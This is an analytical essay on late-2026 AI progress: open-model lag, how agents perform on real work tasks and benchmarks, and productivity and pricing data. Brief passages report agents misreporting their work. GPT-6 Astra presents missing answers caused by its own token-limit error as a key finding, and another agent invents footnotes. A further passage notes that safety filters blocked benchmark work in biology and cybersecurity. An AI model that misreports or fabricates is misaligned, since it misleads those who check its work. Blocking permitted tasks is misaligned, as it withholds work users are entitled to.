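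Three eras are very few for a trend, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is much less than a halving. More importantly, these figures measure how long open models take to match the model that opened an era, while the frontier keeps moving. According to the same analysis, the leading companies released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Open models therefore caught up with Opus 4.5 in fewer months than with o1-preview but ended up more releases behind, because the leaders had time for about three further releases instead of about two.

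Other studies disagree even about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The forum study finds that it was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months by June 2026. These starting points are less than a month apart, but the lag will appear to have shrunk if measured from just before R1's release and may appear to have grown if measured from just after it.

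Cybersecurity results don't settle the question either. AISI found that open models' lag had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. But it warned that open models might not soon repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October, Epoch AI put the best open model 6–7 months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so the lag may not have grown again.

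Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. That fits the evidence better than a lag that shrinks steadily towards zero. Dborin, in *Prediction*, used a chart of these lags to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

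## Do agents succeed at real work?

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capabilities index. Hong reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Agents complete a growing share of real tasks, but they still fail too often for most people to give them a job without checking their work.

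The previous round, which Epoch AI published in October, used 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the planning of research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

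Epoch AI graded the results against a list of the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. On every task, Epoch AI would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean that an employee has only 35% of the work left to do, because the models may have met the easier criteria. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer would have to know enough to run the experiment themselves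 to catch that mistake.

Epoch AI had tried something similar in February, when its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI. All three failed, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that Ho still preferred to start again after giving it about forty comments. Another agent copied an article into the newsletter's publishing system but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding a complicated web tool at the first attempt by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. He gave it a 50% chance of writing the article successfully by around the end of 2028.

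By October, Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Its staff now partly automate that step. The February and October trials used different tasks and grading, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement. Both trials are also small and reflect what one research organisation considers good work.

### Inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

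OpenAI has data on far more tasks, because its researchers use agents all day. For a report in September 2026, it took a random 2% of conversations from January to July, OpenAI staff explained. An AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In November, OpenAI published newer estimates of how often agents complete tasks on their own:

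| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

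With some human help, agents can do much longer tasks. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so this doesn't necessarily contradict a success rate of 35% on tasks of less than a day. In the September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

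Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. By the summer they were delegating longer and more complex work than in January, so if tasks of a given length have also become harder, the table understates how much agents have improved. But researchers rarely ask for things they expect an agent to get wrong, and high-level planning still accounted for very little of the agents' output. The success rates therefore cover only the work that people currently delegate, and agents would probably do worse on a random sample of everything a researcher does.

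Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving.

### Nine hours or 16 minutes?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used the two companies' data to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Projections of METR's time horizon from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

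The four percentages in the table allow a rough check. If tasks typically take 2.8 hours in one row and 5.7 hours in the other, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, METR's curve fits both October figures with a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam is partly luck, because finding the 80% horizon means extending the curve far below two hours. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and with 37% it would be under ten minutes. All of these estimates are far below nine hours.

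Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in agents' tools. He thinks the uncertainty about this adjustment hardly affects his conclusions, and that seems right. In the rough calculation, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 26 minutes if one task in ten was impossible for any agent, and 44 minutes if one in five was. Even 44 minutes is only about a twelfth of the projected nine hours.

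A better reply to Naam is that the two figures measure human time differently. METR mostly times people new to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers work on projects they know. Given the 5- to 18-fold difference Kwa and colleagues found, a repair that takes the software's maintainer 16 minutes could count as a one- to five-hour task on METR's scale.

Naam accepts the distinction but puts the difference at up to tenfold, which is less than either of his gaps. A tenfold correction would shrink the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. With corrections from Kwa and colleagues' range, it would be between twofold and sevenfold. However, no correction is needed if the classifier was estimating how long an outsider would take.

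The nine-hour figure is also less reliable than the 16-minute one. It is projected from index scores, whereas METR's four-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring came from actual attempts. Naam has shown that METR's chart doesn't measure the length of job an agent can do unsupervised in an office, but not that real work is 33 times harder for AI than METR's tasks, because familiarity could account for most of that factor.

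### How failures add up

Naam's figures are for 80% success, while METR's best-known chart is for 50%. Toby Ord has suggested a simple model that connects the two. It works like Sinha and colleagues' formula, except that the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time instead of at each step. If h is the 50% horizon, then:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

In Ord's model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, since it has to get through both days without failing. If the agent's 50% horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third of h. The table compares Ord's model with METR's fitted curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, taking the curve's slope b as 1.

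| | Ord's model | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two days' work | 25% | 33% |
| Success on a five-day week | 3% | 17% |
| 80% horizon | 2.6 hours | 2 hours |
| 99% horizon | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |

Real agents' results look more like those in the right-hand column. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, whereas Ord's model implies about three times. The ratio was four for Mythos Preview. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's data, it was four in March and eight in October. Compared with Ord's model, agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones.

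The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results showed. Averaging over such tasks gives a flatter curve than any single failure rate would. A programmer who learns which tasks her agent can handle may therefore get much better than 80% reliability on those, even if the agent's 80% horizon is short.

A score often doesn't show whether a model makes unpredictable mistakes on any question or always fails the same ones. On a test of answering questions from real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right all five times it tried them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question was equally hard, it must have been right about 91% of the time on each attempt, but a model that always got the same 62.5% right and always failed the rest would have the same score.

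Marcus calls the 50% standard in METR's chart arbitrary. He argues that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI, so measuring success only half the time misses what matters, and he would like to see results at 95% or 99%. He is right for customers who want to leave an agent unsupervised, because an agent with an eight-hour horizon on the chart could be 99% reliable only on jobs of a few minutes.

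But a 50% chance of success can be very useful to someone who checks the work. Suppose a task would take a person eight hours, the agent succeeds half the time, and the person redoes any failures from scratch. If a check takes one hour and always finds the errors, the person spends an average of five hours on the task, one checking and four redoing failures. If the check takes four hours, the agent saves no time. Checking a program that comes with good tests is closer to the first case, and checking GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment is closer to the second.

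Failures that nobody catches take up other people's time. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey in which 40% of 1,150 American workers had received low-quality AI-generated work in the past month, which they or a colleague then had to redo.

Measuring 99% reliability would also be difficult. In 100 attempts, an agent that is 99% reliable will fail once on average, and one that is 97% reliable will fail three times, so the less reliable agent could easily score higher by luck. Testers would need many hundreds of attempts at each task length, and very few faulty tasks. METR's 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable way to compare models, but employers can't use it to decide when to stop checking an agent's work.

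### From expert level to 3%

Several tests use assignments from paid work, and their results differ enormously:

| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Complete professional assignments from a full brief | GPT-5.2 level with experts |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete assignments from working professionals | About 25% completed |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects to a client's standard | Fable 5: 15.8% |
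| GDPx | Do long expert assignments in a simulated workplace | Best model: 12% |
| AA-Briefcase | Complete multi-week projects from thousands of files | Fable 5: 3% fully solved |

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests AI on tasks that hundreds of experts helped model on real work from across the American economy. Epoch AI noted in February that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

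The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers were paid to complete, including architecture, video, web apps and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. Jones reported that the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

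A reader of Hong and colleagues' essay points out that the test has 240 projects, so the best result has gone from six projects to 38. Some of the improvement came from better scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. In May, Marcus guessed that Claude Mythos would score under 20% on this test, and perhaps under 10%. Fable 5 came later and still scored under 20%, but well above 10%.

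A research centre at UC Berkeley created Agents' Last Exam to test predictions that agents would soon replace most knowledge workers. In July, agents completed about one in four assignments, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. On the test's measure that gives partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher in November than its predecessor, at less than a third of the cost.

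SemiAnalysis released the GDPx benchmark in November 2026. One of its finance tasks involves the purchase of a snack company, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The overall scores slightly understate some models' abilities because their safety filters blocked work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

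### Why the results differ so much

Much of the difference comes from who finds the relevant information. A GDPval prompt contains everything the model needs, but at work, finding that information is a large part of the job. An accountant may spend a whole morning finding the right three figures and then finish the calculation in minutes. The better models in AA-Briefcase meet the obvious requirements but miss details they could find only by combining several sources, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

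Grading matters just as much. In AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. A simple example shows how far apart these two measures can be. Suppose a project has 20 criteria, and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
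| 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a project must meet 20 independent criteria, a model that improves from meeting 65% of them to 80% has made a lot of progress but would still finish only about 1% of projects, so a customer who needs a finished project would hardly notice. Improving from 90% to 99% would raise the number of finished projects almost sevenfold. Real criteria are not independent, since a model that misunderstands the assignment will fail many of them at once, so the actual jump would be smaller. Still, the share of finished projects could stay very low for years and then rise quickly. If so, low scores on all-or-nothing tests are weak evidence that full automation is far away.

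GDPval instead measures whether the model's work is as good as an expert's. Both can contain errors, so a model can win the comparison with a report that its user would still have to correct. Experts who graded a sample of the tasks agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

Some assignments also give the model more freedom. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. From that one request, the model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games that ran on the keyboard. Mollick considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though still well behind them in some areas.

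Mollick's results are impressive, and they don't contradict Epoch AI's. Almost any six enjoyable games would have satisfied him, so the model could choose games it was able to make. A designer at Epoch AI has to chart particular data in the house style. When Fable 5.1 tried this, with many examples to learn from, it crammed in too much information. People who give AI open-ended tasks will tend to see what it does best, but employers usually need something specific.

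Clear rules help too. In the same October newsletter, Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty, which the best models had struggled to beat six months earlier. Winning takes a long series of decisions, but the game always shows the available options and whether the player is still alive. GPT-6 Astra had no such signal when its token limit spoiled its experiment.

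### Is the gap growing?

If the gap between benchmarks and real work stays constant, agents will reach the same task lengths in real work, but later. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. METR has measured a doubling every 131 days since 2023, and at that pace agents would handle a given benchmark task length in OpenAI's daily work about 22 months later. At the faster pace since 2024, it would take 15 months. Naam concedes that exponential growth makes up even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. His stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied.

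A gap like this has stayed roughly constant before. Epoch AI noted in February that METR's time horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures but grew at about the same rate.

The rough calculation from OpenAI's table gives a different answer for each success rate:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
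| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Over the same seven months, a benchmark horizon would grow 3.1-fold on METR's trend since 2023 and 5.3-fold on its trend since 2024. At 50% success, the gap therefore grew by about a fifth on the slower trend and doubled on the faster one. At 80% success, it more than doubled on either trend, which agrees with Naam.

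The 50% figures are much more reliable, at least for October, because that month's 50% horizon falls within the range of tasks that OpenAI reported. The 80% figures depend on the slope of the curve, which tiny changes in the data alter. If the success rate on the longer tasks in March had been 12% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would be 17 minutes, and the horizon would appear to have shrunk slightly since then. Naam's own estimate uses monthly data for several task lengths, which is a better basis, but four months is a short time to establish a trend.

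Agents may also fail short tasks for reasons that better models wouldn't fix, such as a vague request or a researcher who changes her mind. The 80% horizon would then lag even if agents were improving quickly. The curve for OpenAI also became flatter between March and October, and METR has warned that a flatter curve can lower the 80% horizon.

On this evidence, agents' success at real work that somebody checks is improving as their benchmark results did, but with a delay that is probably getting somewhat longer. Their ability to work unchecked seems to be improving more slowly, but there is too little data to say by how much. OpenAI's series could settle this within a year if the company keeps its method fixed and publishes success rates for both short and long tasks. It would also help if the researchers recorded how long the tasks would have taken them, so that readers didn't have to guess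 whether the classifier's time estimates assume an expert or a newcomer.

The Remote Labor Index is the best independent check on whether agents succeed at real work, because its projects stay the same and its judges hold every model to the standard of a paid professional. The share of projects that met this standard rose sixfold from Manus to Fable 5, which makes it unlikely that only benchmark scores are improving. But Fable 5 still failed to meet it on about five projects in six.

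## Are better models worth more to those who use them?

So far, most of the evidence suggests that better models help people get more done and that customers still pay extra for them. We would expect neither if cheap models could already do most work as well as it can be done. In experiments, people with newer models finish sooner, though their work isn't always better. Customers send a fast-growing share of their requests to cheap models but still spend most of their money on expensive ones.

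### One research task, two models

The simplest test is to give people the same task but different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) or Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model.

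People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight. The newer model, released four months later, reduced the human time needed by about 45%.

The figure is rough. METR tested only one task and published the result as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies. A program can check the output of that task, and the same people might have gained much less from Fable 5 on work that depends on judgement.

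A model that helps people reach a given result much sooner can also make only a small difference to their final result. Suppose every doubling of working time cuts the script's running time by 10%. If an hour with Fable 5 is worth 1.8 hours with Opus 4.6, then after eight hours the Fable users' script takes only about 9% less time to run than the Opus users' script. A company that spends $10 million a year running the script would save about $900,000, while a student who runs it twice would hardly notice the difference.

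Fable 5 originally cost twice as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If Fable and Opus users used tokens at the same hourly rate, Fable users would pay about 10% more to match the Opus users' result, because they would pay twice as much per hour for 55% as many hours. They would also save 3.6 hours, worth $360 if their time was worth $100 an hour.

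### Translators and consultants

The Yale economist Ali Merali has run two larger randomised experiments, each with 13 models and a control group that worked without AI. Both papers are titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. The first (Merali, 2024) tested 300 professional translators. The second (Merali, 2025) tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks such as revising a report or analysing an experiment.

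| Effect of ten times the training compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Change in time taken | −12.3% | about −6% (could be chance) |
| Change in grade, out of 7 | +0.25 | none (analytical tasks only) |

Larger models helped the slower translators more than the faster ones. Those who had been slower than the median on a first task without AI saved 21.1% of their time with ten times the compute, while the others saved 4.9%. The best translators may have had little left to gain on such short texts.

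In the second experiment, a difference in time as large as the one Merali found would turn up about three times in ten even if compute had no effect. Each year of model progress had a clearer effect, cutting the time per task by about 8%. That figure may be too high because, in this calculation, Merali treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the 8% may come from having any AI at all.

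At 8% a year, halving the time for a task would take more than eight years, whereas METR's participants nearly halved it with a model four months newer. The main reason for the difference is probably that METR's participants spent a whole day on a task that suits agents, while Merali's had ordinary chatbots with hardly any tools. On tasks that needed other software, such as drawing up a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, newer models had no clear effect on Merali's participants. His experiments are good evidence about assistants up to 2025 but provide little evidence about agents.

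Merali estimates that language models could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and the saving on each task. But Merali uses a productivity gain of 175% as the saving, and a saving can't exceed 100%. Workers who become 175% more productive need 64% less time, which lowers the estimate to about 7%. The models in the experiment would already raise productivity by about 5%, so five more years of progress would add only about 2 percentage points.

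### Where the extra quality went

Merali also had experts grade answers to the analytical tasks that the models wrote without human help. Their scores rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 working alone and about 4.35 working with AI, whichever model they used. Those working with AI improved the weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

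A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so they had good reason to aim higher. Most of those with the strongest models could have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Presumably they couldn't tell that it was better than their own work, or they described the task to the model less fully than Merali had. Translators can check a draft against the original sentence by sentence, which may be why better models did improve their grades.

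The graders gave better work higher marks, so the tasks had not reached a ceiling. The limit was how people used the model, which an employer could change.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that better AI can also lower quality when people stop checking its work. Suppose that checking a report costs a worker $20 of her time and catches 90% of errors, and that each error she misses costs her $200. If the AI gets 20% of reports wrong, checking saves her $36 on average, so she checks, and 2% of reports go out wrong. If a better AI gets only 5% wrong, checking saves her just $9, so she stops, and 5% go out wrong. She is better off, but her employer gets more faulty reports than before, unless the employer rewards her for checking.

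### Sending easy work to cheaper models

Even Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5.2, its most expensive public model, for most work. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the company advises using the cheaper Opus 5.5 by default, Fable 5.2 for harder tasks, and smaller models for simple bulk work such as sorting messages. He agrees that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better for most purposes.

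Routing, or sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it, can save a lot of money even within one project. In Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the programming company Cursor describes how it had hundreds of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Planner agents divided the work, and worker agents wrote the code. The agents could not access the internet, the original code or the tests Cursor would use to grade them.

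| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |

The Decoder gives the two middle totals. All four versions eventually passed every test. The workers cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 filled both roles, but only $411 when Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheap model, did the work. The planners cost roughly the same, about $1,200 and $930, so nearly all the saving came from cheaper workers. The frontier planner still accounted for two-thirds of the cheapest bill.

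Lin concludes that few moments in a large task need frontier intelligence. That is plausible for this task, but Cursor profits from selling Composer. Every combination reached the maximum score, so the experiment can't show whether a better model would have produced a better database. A detailed manual also removes much of the work of deciding what to build. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 on its own but graded the result only informally, so there is no proper comparison between Opus alone and Opus with cheap workers. Grok 4.5 did everything for $1,928, so a customer could have had most of the saving without mixing models.

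When a test still leaves room for higher scores, we can calculate what extra capability costs. The scores and prices below come from Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models*. The last column is based on the assumption that each extra point means one more finished task in every hundred.

| Model, at its highest setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost of each further finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
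| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | $5.69 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% | $8.23 | $91 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.5% | $17.32 | about $1,800 |

If each task the AI fails would take a programmer four hours at $100 an hour, moving from Sol to Opus is clearly worth the money, but moving from Opus to Fable is not. Fable 5's half-point lead over Opus could easily be chance, though, and its lead might be larger on longer projects. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over other Claude models grows as tasks get longer and more complex.

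### Requests and money

The best public data on what customers use come from gateways, services that let a company send requests to many models. Vercel, which runs one for software companies, publishes monthly figures. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), open-weight models handled 11% of its tokens in April and 29% in June, but accounted for under 4% of spending. Vercel reported a month later that they handled 36% of tokens in July and accounted for nearly 9% of spending. In July, therefore, a token from a closed model cost about six times as much on average as one from an open-weight model.

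Open-weight models' share has since risen, reaching a record 62% of Vercel's tokens on 22 August, as Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports. The report also gives an average of about half for the preceding two months, which is hard to reconcile with 36% for July. In June, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, so fairly few heavy users probably account for much of the growth.

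Open-weight models have a still higher share on OpenRouter, another gateway. Tunguz, a venture investor who may have money in the companies he writes about, found in June 2026 that they produced 69.1% of the tokens he could classify. He notes that use jumps whenever a new model comes out because developers want to try it, so some of this use is testing. Six months earlier, Tunguz (2025) concluded from OpenRouter data that even drastic differences in price don't fully shift demand, and that closed models keep their pricing power in work where failure is expensive.

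None of these gateways represents the whole market. Companies that use one usually chose it to make switching easy, and the figures leave out subscriptions and direct contracts with developers.

Even perfect data on shares would not show whether work has a ceiling, because a task that a cheap model handles today may have needed a frontier model a year ago. For example, a hypothetical company starts with 100 jobs, all on a frontier model at $1 each. A year later, a cheap model can do most of them for 2 cents each.

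| | First year | Second year, no new work | Second year, harder work appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old jobs on the frontier model | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Old jobs on the cheap model | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| New jobs on the frontier model, at $10 each | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Cheap model's share of jobs | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Frontier model's share of spending | 100% | 85% | 98% |
| Spending on the frontier model | $100 | $10 | $110 |

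The cheap model does 90% of the jobs in both versions of the second year. In one version, the frontier developer has lost 90% of its revenue, and in the other it earns more than before. To tell the two versions apart, we need to know how much customers spend on frontier models in total.

Vercel's June figures look more like the last column. Total spending on the gateway rose 27% in a month, and open-weight models received under 4% of it both before and after, so spending on closed models must have risen by at least a fifth. But some of that growth came from new customers or from small closed models. This pattern would also change within months if the open-weight share of spending kept doubling as it did in July.

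### Cheaper models, dearer tokens

The price of a given level of performance falls quickly, and even the best models have become somewhat cheaper. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June. Its more capable successor, Fable 5.2, costs $8 and $40.

If customers only needed a fixed level of capability, they could keep the savings, and the average price they paid per token would fall. On Vercel's gateway, that price rose by almost 20% in May and held steady in June, while cheap open-weight models nearly tripled their share. The average price of a closed-model token must therefore have risen by roughly half in two months. Many customers were probably moving to more expensive models. They may also have been asking for longer answers, which would raise the average price because output tokens cost about five times as much as input tokens.

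Spending is a poor guide to how much people use the models, because developers sell subscriptions at steep discounts. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's $200 monthly plan includes up to $11,726 worth of Opus 5.5 at list prices, but only $2,460 worth of Fable 5.2. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays about 2 cents for each dollar's worth of Opus and 8 cents for each dollar's worth of Fable. Heavy use at these prices shows that people like the models, but not that they would pay full price.

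### Why the gains hardly show in company accounts

METR's pilot suggests that better models save time, but the AI100 panel found no sign of AI's impact in economic data or companies' returns. This may be because most tasks have already reached their ceiling, or because companies have not yet changed how they work.

These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a company spends five days preparing a bid for a contract, two on writing and three waiting for approvals. An AI model cuts the writing to half a day, and a better one cuts it to a tenth of a day. The better model shortens the whole process from 3.5 days to 3.1, or by 11%, and a manager might reasonably decide it isn't worth paying for. But if the company first cuts the approvals to half a day, the same improvement shortens the process from 1 day to 0.6, or by 40%. The slow approvals had limited the better model's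 value, though the limit seemed to come from the task itself.

Merali's experiment is some evidence for slow reorganisation, since participants lost much of the quality that the best models offered when they edited the models' drafts. An employer who noticed this could have the model write the final version and have people check only the facts. Finding out which jobs to rearrange this way takes time, and the answer changes with every new model.

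The models also used to be worse. In a study of early 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but its new data were only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time those who ran several agents at once. A company's accounts for 2025 therefore cover a period when AI may have been slowing down some of its programmers.

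Profits can also stay flat when AI is useful. If one accounting firm uses AI to halve the time it spends on each tax return, it earns more. If all its competitors do the same, they will probably cut their fees, and most of the benefit will go to their clients.

OpenAI's researchers have had more opportunity than almost anyone to reorganize their work around agents, and their use of AI is still growing. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% from September, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff.

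These answers are hypothetical, and the employees who gave them work for a company that sells the agents and don't pay the list price themselves. Their rising usage doesn't prove that they get more done. The survey measured how much they value frontier agents as a whole, which could be enormous even if the best agent were worth only slightly more to them than the second best.
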